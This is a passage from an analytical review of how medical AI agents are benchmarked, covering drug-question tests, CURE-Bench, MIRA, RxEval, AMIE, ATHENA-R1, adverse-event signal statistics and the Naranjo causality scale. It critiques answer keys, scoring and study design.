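DescriptionPC replaces the drug's name with a description of its uses, mechanism, contraindications and interactions. Gao and colleagues removed the questions that no longer made sense, which left 626. A model must name a drug that fits the description and then answer the question, and it scores only if it gets both right.

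The first three columns of figures below are from the paper or follow from it by subtraction. The last two come from dividing them.

| Model | Right drug | Right answer | Both | Right answer when drug was right | Right answer when drug was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxAgent | 60.1% | 90.4% | 56.5% | 94% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 85.9% | 48.2% | 86% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.6% | 85.3% | 20.1% | 85% | 85% |

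All three models answered about 85% of the questions correctly when they had misidentified the drug. For the two models without tools, accuracy was practically the same when they identified it correctly. A model can therefore do well on questions of this kind without identifying the drug. The description may contain the answer, the wrong options may be easy to spot, or the wrong drug may be closely related to the right one.

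TxAgent scored nine points higher when it had identified the right drug, as expected, because it could then look up the right label. Its score falls from 90.4% to 56.5% if it must both identify the drug and answer the question correctly. This is a sound way to score the test, and the lower figure better indicates how TxAgent would handle a patient who remembers what a tablet is for but not its name.

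### CURE-Bench

Zitnik's group and its partners opened the same kind of test to everyone through the CURE-Bench competition. According to Zitnik Lab's *CUREBench* (2025), 1,622 researchers entered, and 398 teams made 3,383 submissions. NeurIPS's *CURE-Bench* describes two tracks, one for models that reason from internal knowledge alone and one for agents that can use external tools.

The competition's website, CURE-Bench (2025), lists 12 tasks. Ten are DrugPC's tasks without storage, and the other two are treatment recommendation and adverse events. The organisers generated the questions with an extended version of the system behind TxAgent's data. Cofala and colleagues give the sizes of the sets:

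| Set | Options visible | Written answer, then options | Written answer only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 183 | 230 | 46 | 459 |
| Test 1 | 663 | 1,274 | 142 | 2,097 |
| Test 2 | 779 | 1,474 | 238 | 2,491 |

The parts of test 1 add up to 2,079, so one of its figures is probably a misprint. Teams received answers only to the validation questions.

Accuracy was one part of the planned ranking. The website also lists efficiency, the factual accuracy of the reasoning as rated by AI judges, and stability when the organisers reword a question or reorder its options. When Cofala and colleagues moved every answer to a different letter, accuracy generally fell. Clinicians and pharmacists were to review the top five to ten teams and disqualify any that had gamed the metrics.

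Two of the prize-winning entries kept TxAgent and built around it. Cofala and colleagues, who added the DailyMed tool, won an award for open science, and CureAgent came second in the tool track. Its developers, Xie and Zhang, also had up to 60 copies of TxAgent vote on each answer, without a larger model. This raised the score on the second test set from 69.3% to about 74.2%, with most of the gain from the first 15 copies. Voting removes random errors, so the quarter of questions that 60 copies still got wrong are ones on which TxAgent fails consistently.

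### Why 92% became 69%

TxAgent scored 92.1% on open-ended DrugPC questions and 69.3% on CURE-Bench. Its developers created DrugPC and also ran CURE-Bench, with questions from the same pipeline, so the gap can't be explained by TxAgent doing well only on its developers' own questions.

TxAgent scores lower on CURE-Bench than on DrugPC partly because DrugPC is mostly lookup, while CURE-Bench includes treatment choices, which are harder for TxAgent. It scored 86.8% on TreatmentPC with answer options and 75.0% without. If every question in the second test set were as hard as those in TreatmentPC, TxAgent would score about 79%, given the set's mix of formats and excluding questions that have no options at all. Its actual score is ten points lower than that, so the treatment choices can't explain the whole gap.

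The same calculation predicts 41% for the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, but Xie and Zhang measured 29.7%, about 11 points lower. Llama had neither tools nor training in treatment questions, yet it fell short by nearly the same amount as TxAgent. This suggests that harder questions or stricter marking in the competition explain TxAgent's shortfall better than over-tuning to its own benchmarks does.

Formatting probably accounts for much of the gap. Xie and Zhang sorted 73 of TxAgent's wrong answers on the validation set. Reasoning or retrieval had gone wrong in 48 of them. In 14, software couldn't extract a final answer from the output, and in another nine TxAgent had ignored the instructions, for example by writing free text where it had to pick an option. So nearly a third of the errors were not medical. If the same share held on the second test set, fixing them would add almost ten points and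 bring TxAgent to 79%, the score expected from the TreatmentPC comparison. This estimate is uncertain because the errors come from a different set of questions, and Xie and Zhang think that failures to use retrieved evidence were more common on the test sets.

They also blame long reasoning traces. On the questions they analysed, accuracy fell from 94% to 87.9% when the trace passed 12,000 tokens. Even if every test question had needed a trace that long, trace length would explain only about six percentage points, and long traces may be a sign of hard questions.

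A score of 69% is a better first estimate than 92% of how TxAgent would do on mixed questions about drugs, though a program that repaired the format of its answers would probably raise that score.

### Triamcinolone for a 12-year-old

Gao and colleagues illustrate TxAgent's advantage over DeepSeek-R1 with the question introduced in the first section. A 12-year-old boy has inherited high cholesterol and patchy hair loss from alopecia areata. Which drug should he avoid because of side effects in children? The options are triamcinolone, Zocor (simvastatin), "both medications are safe" and "neither medication is safe".

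According to the answer key, the patient should avoid triamcinolone. TxAgent gave the same answer, citing suppression of the adrenal glands, Cushing's syndrome (the effects of too much steroid in the body) and raised pressure inside the skull. DeepSeek-R1 chose "both medications are safe", stating that the treatment is local and that nothing in this case contraindicates it. Gao and colleagues mark this as a hallucination. The ATHENA-R1 paper reuses the case, with ATHENA-R1 in place of TxAgent.

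The ATHENA-R1 paper cites the label of Kenalog-10, an injectable triamcinolone that the FDA approved for uses including alopecia areata, where doctors inject it into the bald patches. The label advises doctors to monitor children on steroids, including their growth, but it does not rule out the drug for children. The three harms in TxAgent's answer match those in the standard paragraph on children in labels for triamcinolone creams, which advises using the smallest amount that works. DeepSeek-R1 was therefore right that there is no contraindication, but it understated the side effects. Repeated or large doses can suppress the adrenal glands even when the drug is injected into the skin.

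Steroids applied to or injected into the skin are also ordinary treatment for patchy alopecia areata in children. A paediatric dermatologist would probably start a 12-year-old boy on a strong steroid cream or lotion. Injections would be an option if he had only a few patches and could tolerate the needles. Pain is usually the main obstacle to injections in children, and doctors limit the adrenal risk by keeping the total dose low and spacing out the sessions. Zocor's label covers inherited high cholesterol from the age of ten.

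So a specialist would most likely accept DeepSeek-R1's option but object to the word "safe" and to the question's assumption that one of the drugs must be wrong. Following the answer key would also take away a standard treatment for the boy's hair loss and leave him with Zocor, which does not treat hair loss.

The route of administration also matters, and it isn't stated in the question. Repeated injections into a muscle would expose his whole body to the drug, which would make the answer in the key much easier to defend.

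The automatic checks were unlikely to catch the problem. In two of them GPT-4o compared the question with label text, and in the third it judged whether the explanation of the answer was logical. Triamcinolone's label has a paragraph of warnings about children, while Zocor's, as TxAgent reports it, notes no significant effect on growth or sexual maturation. From these labels, triamcinolone looks like the drug to avoid, and an explanation based on that contrast would seem logical. But the comparison leaves out how much of the drug a boy with a few bald patches would receive. The human reviewers kept the question.

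### Whose answer is the right one

A score on TreatmentPC measures how often a system finds the label text that separates one drug from another and draws the same conclusion from it as GPT-4o did. This skill is useful because overlooked contraindications harm patients. But the score counts a dangerous recommendation and a second-best one as equal errors, and it doesn't test how a system chooses among drugs that the labels all permit. It can also mark a medically sound answer wrong, as it did with DeepSeek-R1's answer on triamcinolone.

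A system that reads drug labels will tend to agree with an answer key made from them, even where the key is wrong, so doubtful keys don't affect all models equally. Zitnik's group chose the triamcinolone and heart-attack questions as illustrations, and a specialist could dispute the key to either one. Two examples are little evidence about the other questions. Still, ATHENA-R1's lead over GPT-5 when it matches its own answers is only 12 questions out of 456, and a small number of wrong keys could produce that.

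Other benchmarks take their answer keys from clinical guidelines or clinicians' decisions instead of drug labels. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) uses three that test whether models can follow clinical guidelines. MedGUIDE has 7,747 multiple-choice questions, and the correct answer to each is the recommendation reached by following a guideline's decision tree. MEGA-CDP has 7,458 cases and also scores the path through the tree. LungCURE, with 1,000 cases, is the only one of the three that uses clinicians' own decisions as its key. Guidelines can rank permitted drugs, which labels can't, but they mostly cover one disease at a time. A clinician considers the whole patient, although another clinician might have decided differently.

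TreatmentPC has 456 questions, few enough for a panel of specialists to answer without seeing the answer key. Dropping the questions on which the panel rejects the key, and scoring the models again on the rest, would make the test more trustworthy.

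## Treatment planning for real patients

A treatment plan involves more than choosing a drug. Suppose a doctor switches the 77-year-old man with diabetes and early kidney disease from hydrochlorothiazide to chlorthalidone, a related drug. The doctor has to set a dose and make sure the patient stops the old tablet before starting the new one. Chlorthalidone can lower potassium and reduce kidney function, so the patient needs a blood test a few weeks later. If his eGFR has fallen below 45, the doctor also has to reconsider his metformin. In hospital, the doctor must also choose how to give each drug, such as by tablet or drip, and may change the orders several times a day.

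The answer to a TreatmentPC question is usually just a drug name, so other tests are needed to show whether a system can do the rest of treatment planning.

### From cancer cases to a hospital record

Dyke Ferber, Jakob Kather and colleagues published an early planning agent for oncology in *Nature Cancer* in 2025. It ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so its results are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 could call models that read tissue slides and scans, query a database of cancer mutations, search PubMed and the web, and retrieve passages from oncology guidelines.

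The team tested the agent on 20 realistic cases of gastrointestinal cancer. It made 87.5% of the tool calls the cases required, and clinicians judged 91.0% of its statements correct and 75.5% of its citations accurate. Its answers covered 87.2% of the points the clinicians expected, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 alone. Much of that gap is unsurprising, because GPT-4 alone had neither the image-reading models nor the guidelines.

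Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, then moved from written cases to a simulated health record. They tested their agent, MIRA, which runs on GPT-4o, on 574 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. The cases cover eight diagnoses, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung). A second language model plays the patient and answers from the recorded history. MIRA questions this patient, orders tests, reads the recorded results, prescribes, books surgery and arranges admission.

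To prescribe, MIRA calls a tool with the drug, dose, unit, route, frequency and duration. For fields such as the route, the tool accepts only values from a fixed list, which prevents MIRA from ordering a route that doesn't exist but not from choosing the wrong one.

MIRA looks up information about the patient but has no tool for reading drug labels or guidelines, so it relies on what GPT-4o learned about drugs in training. ATHENA-R1 looks up drugs but takes the description of the patient as given. A planning system would need to look up both patient and drug information.

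### MIRA's prescriptions

MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of a shared set of 311 cases correctly, and four board-certified physicians diagnosed 78.1%. Its medication results come from separate tests.

One test measured how well MIRA recorded the medicines that patients already took at home, a task closer to transcription than to treatment planning. MIRA listed 95.2% of the drugs in the hospital's record, and 99.6% of the drugs it listed were correct. The *Peer Review File* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the paper compared MIRA with physicians on this task and reported 94.6% for MIRA and 5.1% for physicians. A referee objected that physicians had often written "continue home meds", which scored zero. The main text of the published paper omits this comparison.

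In another test, a board-certified physician checked 468 prescriptions that MIRA wrote for 56 patients:

| Part of the prescription | Correct |
|---|---|
| Written instructions | 467 (99.8%) |
| Length of treatment | 466 (99.6%) |
| Frequency | 464 (99.1%) |
| Dose unit | 460 (98.3%) |
| Dose number | 457 (97.6%) |
| Route | 453 (96.8%) |

These rates are high, but each patient had about eight prescriptions, so even a small error rate can affect many patients. The 11 wrong doses could have affected as many as one patient in five, and the 15 wrong routes as many as one in four. The total also mixes new orders with home medicines, which MIRA mostly had to copy.

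The physician also screened one output for each of the 56 patients for six kinds of danger. The physician found no serious drug interactions, allergy conflicts, unsafe opioid orders, doses unsuited to the patient's kidneys or risky combinations of drugs that affect heart rhythm. Three patients had overlapping treatments, which the physician considered reasonable but poorly explained. Finding no serious interactions in 56 patients is encouraging, but a system that caused a serious interaction in one of every 20 patients could produce the same result by chance.

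MIRA's largest advantage was in following guidelines. A language model checked new hospital prescriptions against published recommendations, and MIRA's adherence was on average 35 percentage points higher than that of the board-certified physicians. In pancreatitis, for example, MIRA was more likely to order intravenous fluids. A physician who reviewed 256 of the checking model's judgements agreed with 94.5% of them, so the checks seem reliable. But experienced doctors know that pancreatitis needs fluids, so some probably didn't enter routine orders on an unfamiliar form, as had happened with home medicines.

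The guideline comparison also covers only patients whom both MIRA and the physicians diagnosed correctly. It therefore leaves out the patients MIRA misdiagnosed, about one in nine of the 574 cases, who were the most likely to receive the wrong drugs.

An agent can also look thorough just by ordering many tests. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) compares how a later version, MIRA-v2, and a newer agent, Decision2Care, choose tests in 546 cases. Decision2Care requested 49.7% of the blood tests in the patients' records, and MIRA-v2 running on Claude Sonnet 5 requested 43.9%. But Decision2Care did worse on a measure that penalises extra tests, scoring 0.713 against 0.580, where 0 is a perfect match. A guideline score that gives credit for including the right drug could also reward long lists.

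### Choosing the exact order

*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of prescribing, built from the same hospital database. It divides hospital stays into single prescribing moments, producing 1,547 questions about 584 patients. For each question, a model reads the patient's history, allergies and home medicines, followed by a timeline of test results, scans, procedures and earlier orders. It must then pick every order that the patient's doctors wrote at that moment. Each option is a drug with a dose and a route. On average, a question has seven options, two of them correct.

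A language model creates the wrong options by writing out the reasoning behind a real order and then changing or dropping one step. For example, doctors ordered levofloxacin for a patient with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy. If the model drops the allergy, the reasoning leads to amoxicillin-clavulanate, a common treatment that this patient can't take. A physician reviewed 95 of these wrong options and judged 92 clearly inappropriate and three debatable.

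Chen and colleagues tested 16 models without any tools. The table shows six of them and a baseline that picks at random.

| Model | All orders right | Share of chosen orders that were right | Share of right orders chosen | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1% | 76.5% | 84.6% | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 79.2% | 70.3% | 71.9 |
| GPT-5 | 48.7% | 80.4% | 69.0% | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0% | 74.2% | 75.3% | 71.7 |
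| GPT-4o | 21.7% | 57.9% | 68.3% | 58.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 36.7% | 71.5% | 45.2 |
| Random choice | 1.1% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 31.3 |

F1, here on a scale of 0 to 100, combines the two columns before it. It counts ordering too much and ordering too little as equally bad, but which is worse for a patient depends on the drug. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to order too much and GPT-5 too little. The abstract gives 46.1% as the best score for getting every order right, but GPT-5 reached 48.7%. GPT-5's rate of fully correct answers fell from 69.2% when the doctors had ordered one drug to 6.0% when they had ordered seven or more.

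GPT-4o, the model behind MIRA, got every order right on only about a fifth of RxEval's questions, although a physician approved nearly all of MIRA's doses. The physician judged whether each of MIRA's prescriptions was acceptable, whereas RxEval concentrates on new decisions, includes plausible alternatives and marks the whole answer wrong for one mistake.

Chen and colleagues sort the errors of the strongest models into two kinds. In oversight errors, the model ignores a fact stated in the record. GPT-5.4 chose the blood thinner enoxaparin for a patient with a recorded allergy to heparin, a closely related drug. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose concentrated glucose for a patient whose blood glucose was already high, at 151 mg/dL. In reasoning errors, the model identifies the relevant fact but doesn't draw the right conclusion from it. GPT-5.4 chose intravenous magnesium, which the kidneys clear, for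 a patient whose creatinine of 2.3 mg/dL pointed to poor kidney function. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose labetalol for high blood pressure caused by alcohol withdrawal.

The researchers then took 137 questions on which two smaller Gemini models had chosen a drug that the patient was allergic to, and repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt. This corrected 117 of the errors (85.4%). The models could evidently identify which drugs to avoid, though the repeated list may also have worked as a hint that allergies mattered. Better drug databases would not have prevented these errors, because the missed information was in the patient's record. A program that checks every order against the allergy list would catch many of them.

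RxEval's answer key is open to question. It treats the Boston doctors' orders from 2008 to 2019 as the correct answers, but those orders may not reflect current practice. Ferber and colleagues chose not to grade MIRA's new prescriptions against them for that reason. The physician who checked RxEval's wrong options wasn't asked whether the right ones were still the best treatment. Chen and colleagues also used GPT-5 models to explain each order, and dropped moments where no explanation passed their checks. This will often have excluded decisions that depended on something missing from the record, such as a conversation at the bedside.

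### Revising a plan over three visits

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) extends AMIE, a research system from Google, from diagnosis to treatment over several visits. One part of the system chats with the patient while another writes the management plan. Both use Gemini models, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the base.

The planning part can draw on 627 clinical guidelines, which are too long together for the model to read at once. The model writes up to five search queries, and a program compares them with the guidelines' titles and summaries. The model then receives about six guidelines in full, drafts four plans and merges them into one, with a citation for each recommendation. The search happens once per plan, so this is closer to conventional retrieval than to a loop of repeated searches. But because the model can go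 back to the complete guidelines as it reasons, it is less likely to miss a relevant line than a system working from short passages.

To test AMIE, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios, each with three visits. Trained actors played every patient twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians, in random order. Specialists then rated both plans without knowing which one came from AMIE.

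| Specialists' judgement (AMIE / physicians) | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan appropriate | 95% / 72% | 96% / 80% | 98% / 81% |
| Treatments appropriate | 87% / 66% | 90% / 62% | 94% / 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% / 62% | 95% / 65% | 95% / 67% |

A precise plan names the antibiotic, dose, route and duration instead of just saying to prescribe an antibiotic. The physicians typed their plans as free text. In a real clinic, ordering software would require them to enter the dose, so part of the gap in precision between them and AMIE would probably disappear. The scenarios also followed British guidelines, which physicians in Canada and India had less reason to know. They could consult the same documents for as long as they liked, but were unlikely to read six in full for each visit, as AMIE did.

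Liévin and colleagues also tested drug knowledge with RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions based on US drug labels and the British National Formulary. Pharmacists revised the questions and rated their difficulty.

| RxQA questions | AMIE, from memory | AMIE, with look-up | Physicians, from memory | Physicians, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (282) | 52.8% | 73.8% | 46.6% | 67.4% |
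| Harder (318) | 50.6% | 57.9% | 41.5% | 47.8% |

Looking up information added 21 points on the easier questions but only about seven on the harder ones, for both AMIE and physicians. Even with the right label, physicians got more than half of the harder questions wrong. Some of the harder questions may be faulty, since that group includes any that the pharmacists rated impossible. Scores from memory are lower than they would be on typical questions, because the researchers selected questions that Gemini needed the label to answer. Newer models, including GPT-5, did about as well as AMIE when they received the labels directly.

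### How physicians rated ATHENA-R1

Gao and colleagues tested ATHENA-R1 on cases from real hospital patients. Three physicians each rated its answers to three cases from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. The table shows each physician's average rating.

| Case | Physicians' averages | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ACE inhibitor after bypass surgery | 3.50, 3.38, 3.50 | 0.07 |
| Antibiotic for a woman with a mechanical heart valve | 2.75, 3.63, 4.25 | 0.75 |
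| Beta-blocker for a woman with severe asthma | 4.75, 4.38, 2.17 | 1.40 |

The physicians agreed most closely on the bypass case, which they gave middling scores. In the beta-blocker case, one physician's score was less than half as high as the others'. Gao and colleagues link the disagreement to guidelines that don't recommend a single treatment. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the ratings are least reliable when guidelines don't settle on one treatment, which is when a doctor would most want help.

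The paper's headline rating is 4.63 for task success, which it describes as the average of nine ratings, all 4 or higher. Nine whole-number scores cannot average 4.63, but eight can (37 divided by 8). The lowest physician average, 2.17, matches six scores totaling 13, so that physician probably left two criteria blank, and task success was probably one of them. If so, the headline figure excludes the physician who rated the beta-blocker answer lowest. Gao and colleagues present the three cases as illustrations and rely on a larger study with rare-disease experts for their systematic comparison.

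The antibiotic case shows how picking a drug differs from planning treatment. The 68-year-old woman had an infected wound after knee surgery, and her doctors were considering levofloxacin. ATHENA-R1 identified the drug's well-known interaction with warfarin, her usual blood thinner, as the decisive risk and suggested alternatives such as vancomycin. But her doctors had stopped the warfarin for the operation, and the case notes describe her current dose of enoxaparin as too low to protect her heart valve. A clot on the valve could kill her, so a full plan would also say when to restart proper anticoagulation, and the choice of antibiotic would depend on that date.

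### Enalapril or lisinopril

In the bypass case, a 67-year-old man with heart failure is two days past his operation. His usual eGFR is 52, which is stage 3 kidney disease, although the paper calls it stage 2. Contrast dye from a heart scan before surgery lowered it to 42. The question is which ACE inhibitors he can take now. ATHENA-R1 preferred enalapril to his usual lisinopril, citing reversible effects on kidney tests, no contraindication for chronic kidney disease and fewer reports of harm.

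These reasons give little basis for choosing between the drugs. Lisinopril's label doesn't list chronic kidney disease as a contraindication either. The statement about reversibility in enalapril's label comes from trials in people with narrowed kidney arteries, and older lisinopril labels cite experience with another ACE inhibitor that suggests the same. Lisinopril is one of the most widely prescribed drugs in the United States, so we would expect more reports of harm even if it were no riskier than enalapril. Rates from the two labels would not be comparable either.

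A large difference in kidney safety would also be biologically surprising. Both drugs block the same enzyme, and blocking it lowers the pressure in the kidney's filters. Both also leave the body mainly through the kidneys. The contrast ATHENA-R1 found is therefore probably between the drugs' labels rather than the drugs themselves.

A better argument for enalapril is that, in large trials, people with heart failure lived longer on it than on a placebo, whereas the main heart-failure trial of lisinopril compared high doses with low ones. Even so, US heart-failure guidelines list both drugs without ranking one above the other, and many doctors would go back to the one he took before.

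When he restarts the drug probably matters more than which drug he takes. He needed medication to support his blood pressure for 12 hours after surgery, and his kidney function has only just stabilised. His doctor would have to decide whether to wait, how low to start, and when to recheck creatinine and potassium. He also takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day, which his doctor should reassess now that his eGFR is 42. The question put to ATHENA-R1 did not cover any of these issues.

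### Patients who never took the drug

No patient in these studies received a treatment because an agent recommended it. A hospital record shows only what happened after the treatment the doctors chose, so if MIRA orders a different antibiotic, researchers can't tell from the record whether the patient would have recovered sooner or had a reaction. They have to measure agreement with doctors, guidelines or expert opinion instead, which is not the same as benefit to the patient. Fan and colleagues found that studies of medical agents evaluate safety and effects on clinical work less consistently than accuracy.

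The agents also don't have to deal with the results of their own decisions. The AMIE scenarios set out in advance how each patient would respond to treatment, so a poor choice at the first visit couldn't make the patient worse by the second. In RxEval, the earlier orders in the timeline are the real doctors' orders. MIRA's cases end at admission. These tests give the least coverage to monitoring a drug and correcting a mistake, which are central to planning.

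MIRA's referees noted that every patient in its main dataset had a known diagnosis and needed admission. Ferber and colleagues replied in part with 80 constructed cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed admission, but also nine of the 42 who didn't. The referees also pointed out that when MIRA requested a test the hospital had never run, the result came back as unavailable, so MIRA could not follow up an idea even if it was better than the original doctors' own.

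The simulated patients also gave unusually reliable histories, because the model playing each patient had a written history to draw on. Ferber and colleagues had a language model reword questions that physicians and MIRA had asked, and a fresh copy of the simulated patient gave answers consistent with the original ones 99.4% of the time. A real patient on nine medicines may forget to mention two of them, or may have stopped taking a third without telling anyone. A plan based on that patient's account could be wrong even if every dose in it were correct.

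## Adverse-effect prediction

A doctor who chooses a drug also has to judge what harm it might do. Researchers use the name adverse-effect prediction for at least four tasks, and a system that does one well may do another badly. Suppose a blood test shows that the 77-year-old man with diabetes and early kidney disease, who takes an ACE inhibitor, has too much potassium:

| Task | Question | Evidence |
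|---|---|---|
| Look up a known reaction | Does the drug's label list high potassium? | The label |
| Infer an interaction | Would a second drug that makes the kidneys retain potassium push it higher still? | How each drug acts in the body |
| Find a signal | Do reports of harm mention high potassium more often with this drug than with others? | A database of reports, such as FAERS |
| Judge one case | Did the ACE inhibitor cause his high potassium? | His own history |

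Looking up a reaction means finding the right passage in a drug's label, which ATHENA-R1 did reliably on DrugPC. Inferring an interaction requires two facts and a link between them, such as the enzyme CYP2D6 in the Prozac and Xolremdi case. A correct link shows that an effect is possible, but not how large it is. The other two tasks need evidence that labels don't contain.

### Finding a signal in reports

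To look for a signal, a program sorts all the reports by whether they name the drug and whether they name the reaction. In this invented example, the reaction is kidney failure:

| | Kidney failure | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on drug X | a = 200 | b = 9,800 |
| Reports on all other drugs | c = 10,000 | d = 980,000 |

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) divides the odds in the first row by the odds in the second:

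ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (200 / 9,800) / (10,000 / 980,000) = 2.0

So the odds that a report concerns kidney failure are twice as high for drug X as for other drugs. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance, is

exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

and here it runs from 1.74 to 2.30. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of drugs and muscle breakdown, uses three conditions for a signal. The lower end of the interval must be above 1, there must be more than 100 reports of the reaction with the drug, and the result must pass a significance test that corrects for the number of drugs. Drug X would meet all three.

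Even if every case were reported, the table couldn't give a rate, because it doesn't show how many people took the drug. For drug X, 200 reports would mean one case in 500 people if 100,000 took it, but one in 50,000 if 10 million did.

The ratio can also change when the drug's safety hasn't. An FDA official's presentation, *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* (De, 2018), lists media attention, lawsuits and time on the market among the things that affect reporting. If a news story prompted 200 more people to report kidney failure with drug X, the ROR would rise from 2.0 to 4.0 even if the drug harmed no more people. If instead drug X caused nausea and drew 19,600 reports of it, the ROR for kidney failure would drop from 2.0 to 0.67, and the drug would seem to protect the kidneys.

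De considers FAERS especially good for events that are otherwise rare, and useful for events that occur soon after a dose. De finds it less useful for common events, for the worsening of an existing disease and for comparing drugs of the same class. ATHENA-R1 made this last kind of comparison, between enalapril and lisinopril. The FDA is stricter and rules out any comparison between drugs in its notes on the data. Since the ROR compares drugs, a high value is only a reason to investigate.

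A tool that returns only the number of reports naming a drug and a reaction gives a model one of the four counts. The other three can be hard to get from databases outside the United States. Mukhopadhyay and Markatou (2025) note in *SurVigilance* that the public versions of the World Health Organization's database and of the Dutch and Danish ones offer only totals for each drug, while anyone can download FAERS in full.

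### Judging one patient's case

A safety signal concerns thousands of reports. To judge whether a drug caused one patient's reaction, drug-safety staff often use the Naranjo scale, a set of ten questions that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. An answer of "do not know" always scores 0. LiverTox, a US government reference on drug-induced liver injury, reproduces the questions.

| Question | Yes | No |
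|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did it come back when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 |
| 6. Did it come back with a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
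| 7. Did a test find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 |
| 8. Did its severity follow the dose? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Has the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more makes the link definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful.

Suppose the 77-year-old man's potassium rose two weeks after he started the ACE inhibitor and fell when he stopped. The label lists the reaction (+1), the timing fits (+2), stopping helped (+1) and a blood test confirmed it (+1), for a total of 5. The category then depends on question 5, which covers other possible causes. If his doctor rules them out, the total is 7, or probable. If the doctor thinks his kidney disease could have caused the rise on its own, the total is 4, or possible. LiverTox's instructions don't count a risk factor as another cause,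 but careful doctors could disagree about whether his kidney disease is a risk factor or a cause.

Such disagreements are common. Raters often report kappa, which measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. According to LiverTox, three of the Naranjo scale's developers reached kappas of 0.64 to 0.71 on 63 cases. But when two reviewers used the scale on 225 suspected liver injuries, they agreed on only 45% of them, with a kappa of 0.17. Experts' Naranjo ratings are therefore an inconsistent standard for evaluating any system.

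### MARCA

Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, published in October, divide the work of the Naranjo scale among four agents:

1. A literature agent searches PubMed for the drug and the event and summarises up to three articles.
2. A label agent checks whether the drug's label lists the event. If it finds no exact match, it judges whether the drug could plausibly cause the event.
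3. An evidence agent classifies the event as a sign, which others can observe or measure, or a symptom, which only the patient feels.
4. A clinical agent reads the case and the literature summary and writes a report on the likely cause.

The literature and clinical agents run on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other two on DeepSeek-V3.2. For questions 2, 5 and 10, where earlier models did badly, MARCA can also retrieve similar cases that experts have scored. It searches cases with the same drug first, then cases with related drugs, then the whole collection. For question 10 it matches only the name of the event.

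The agents supply the reasoning, but a junior assessor reads it and assigns the points, so the results describe a person working with MARCA. The same assessor seems to have scored these cases earlier for the reference standard, which a senior expert then reviewed. If so, remembering those scores could have raised the agreement.

The test used 215 FAERS reports from the first half of 2025, which contain 1,562 pairs of a drug and an event.

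| | Agreement with experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Question 2 (timing) | 96.8% | 0.49 |
| Question 5 (other causes) | 85.4% | 0.27 |
| Question 10 (objective evidence) | 96.8% | 0.92 |
| Final category | 79.4% | 0.59 |

Agreement on the final category is easy to overrate because the experts rated 867 of the pairs doubtful, 685 possible, ten probable and none definite. A program that always answered "doubtful" would have agreed with them 55.5% of the time. On question 5, chance alone would produce about 80% agreement. With MARCA's reports, the assessor scored this question higher than the experts did for 23 pairs and lower for 205, mostly by accepting another cause more readily. Lopez and colleagues point out that these differences don't show who was right.

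Both sides scored every pair zero on questions 4 and 6 to 9, because FAERS reports hardly ever record a second exposure, a placebo or a drug level. Half the scale therefore had no effect on the scores. Agreement on question 1, the simple label lookup, was 89.3%, below the researchers' target of 95%. One patient's report supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs, almost a quarter of the total.

The near-perfect result on question 10 probably arose because the experts, like the evidence agent, judged by the type of event. The agent sees only the event's name, so it can't tell whether anyone examined or tested the patient. The experts' written procedure required a documented finding, not just the event's name. Yet they gave the point to about 72% of pairs, although the structured reports they worked from have no field for test results.

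Lopez and colleagues also compared scores with and without retrieval on 60 pairs. With retrieval, agreement with the experts rose from 65.0% to 83.3% on question 5 and from 18.3% to 100% on question 10. But they had chosen these pairs because the scores without retrieval disagreed with the experts on at least one of the three questions, so almost any second attempt would have looked better. The retrieved examples were also the same experts' scores for other cases in the test. The event's name largely decides the score on question 10, so one scored case of a rash nearly reveals the answer for another. The researchers also report that they could not trace the saved retrieval scores back to the original runs.

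A single model did much worse in a related study, *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2 scored 723 FAERS reports, and its final categories matched the experts' in 45.0% of cases. Much of the difference from MARCA comes from question 2. Treatment dates are usually missing, and the experts then gave 0, whereas GPT-5.2 often gave 2 because the context implied that the drug came first. This inference was reasonable, since people who report a side effect normally mean that it followed the drug. MARCA's retrieval prompt follows the experts' convention by setting the score to 0 when both dates are missing.

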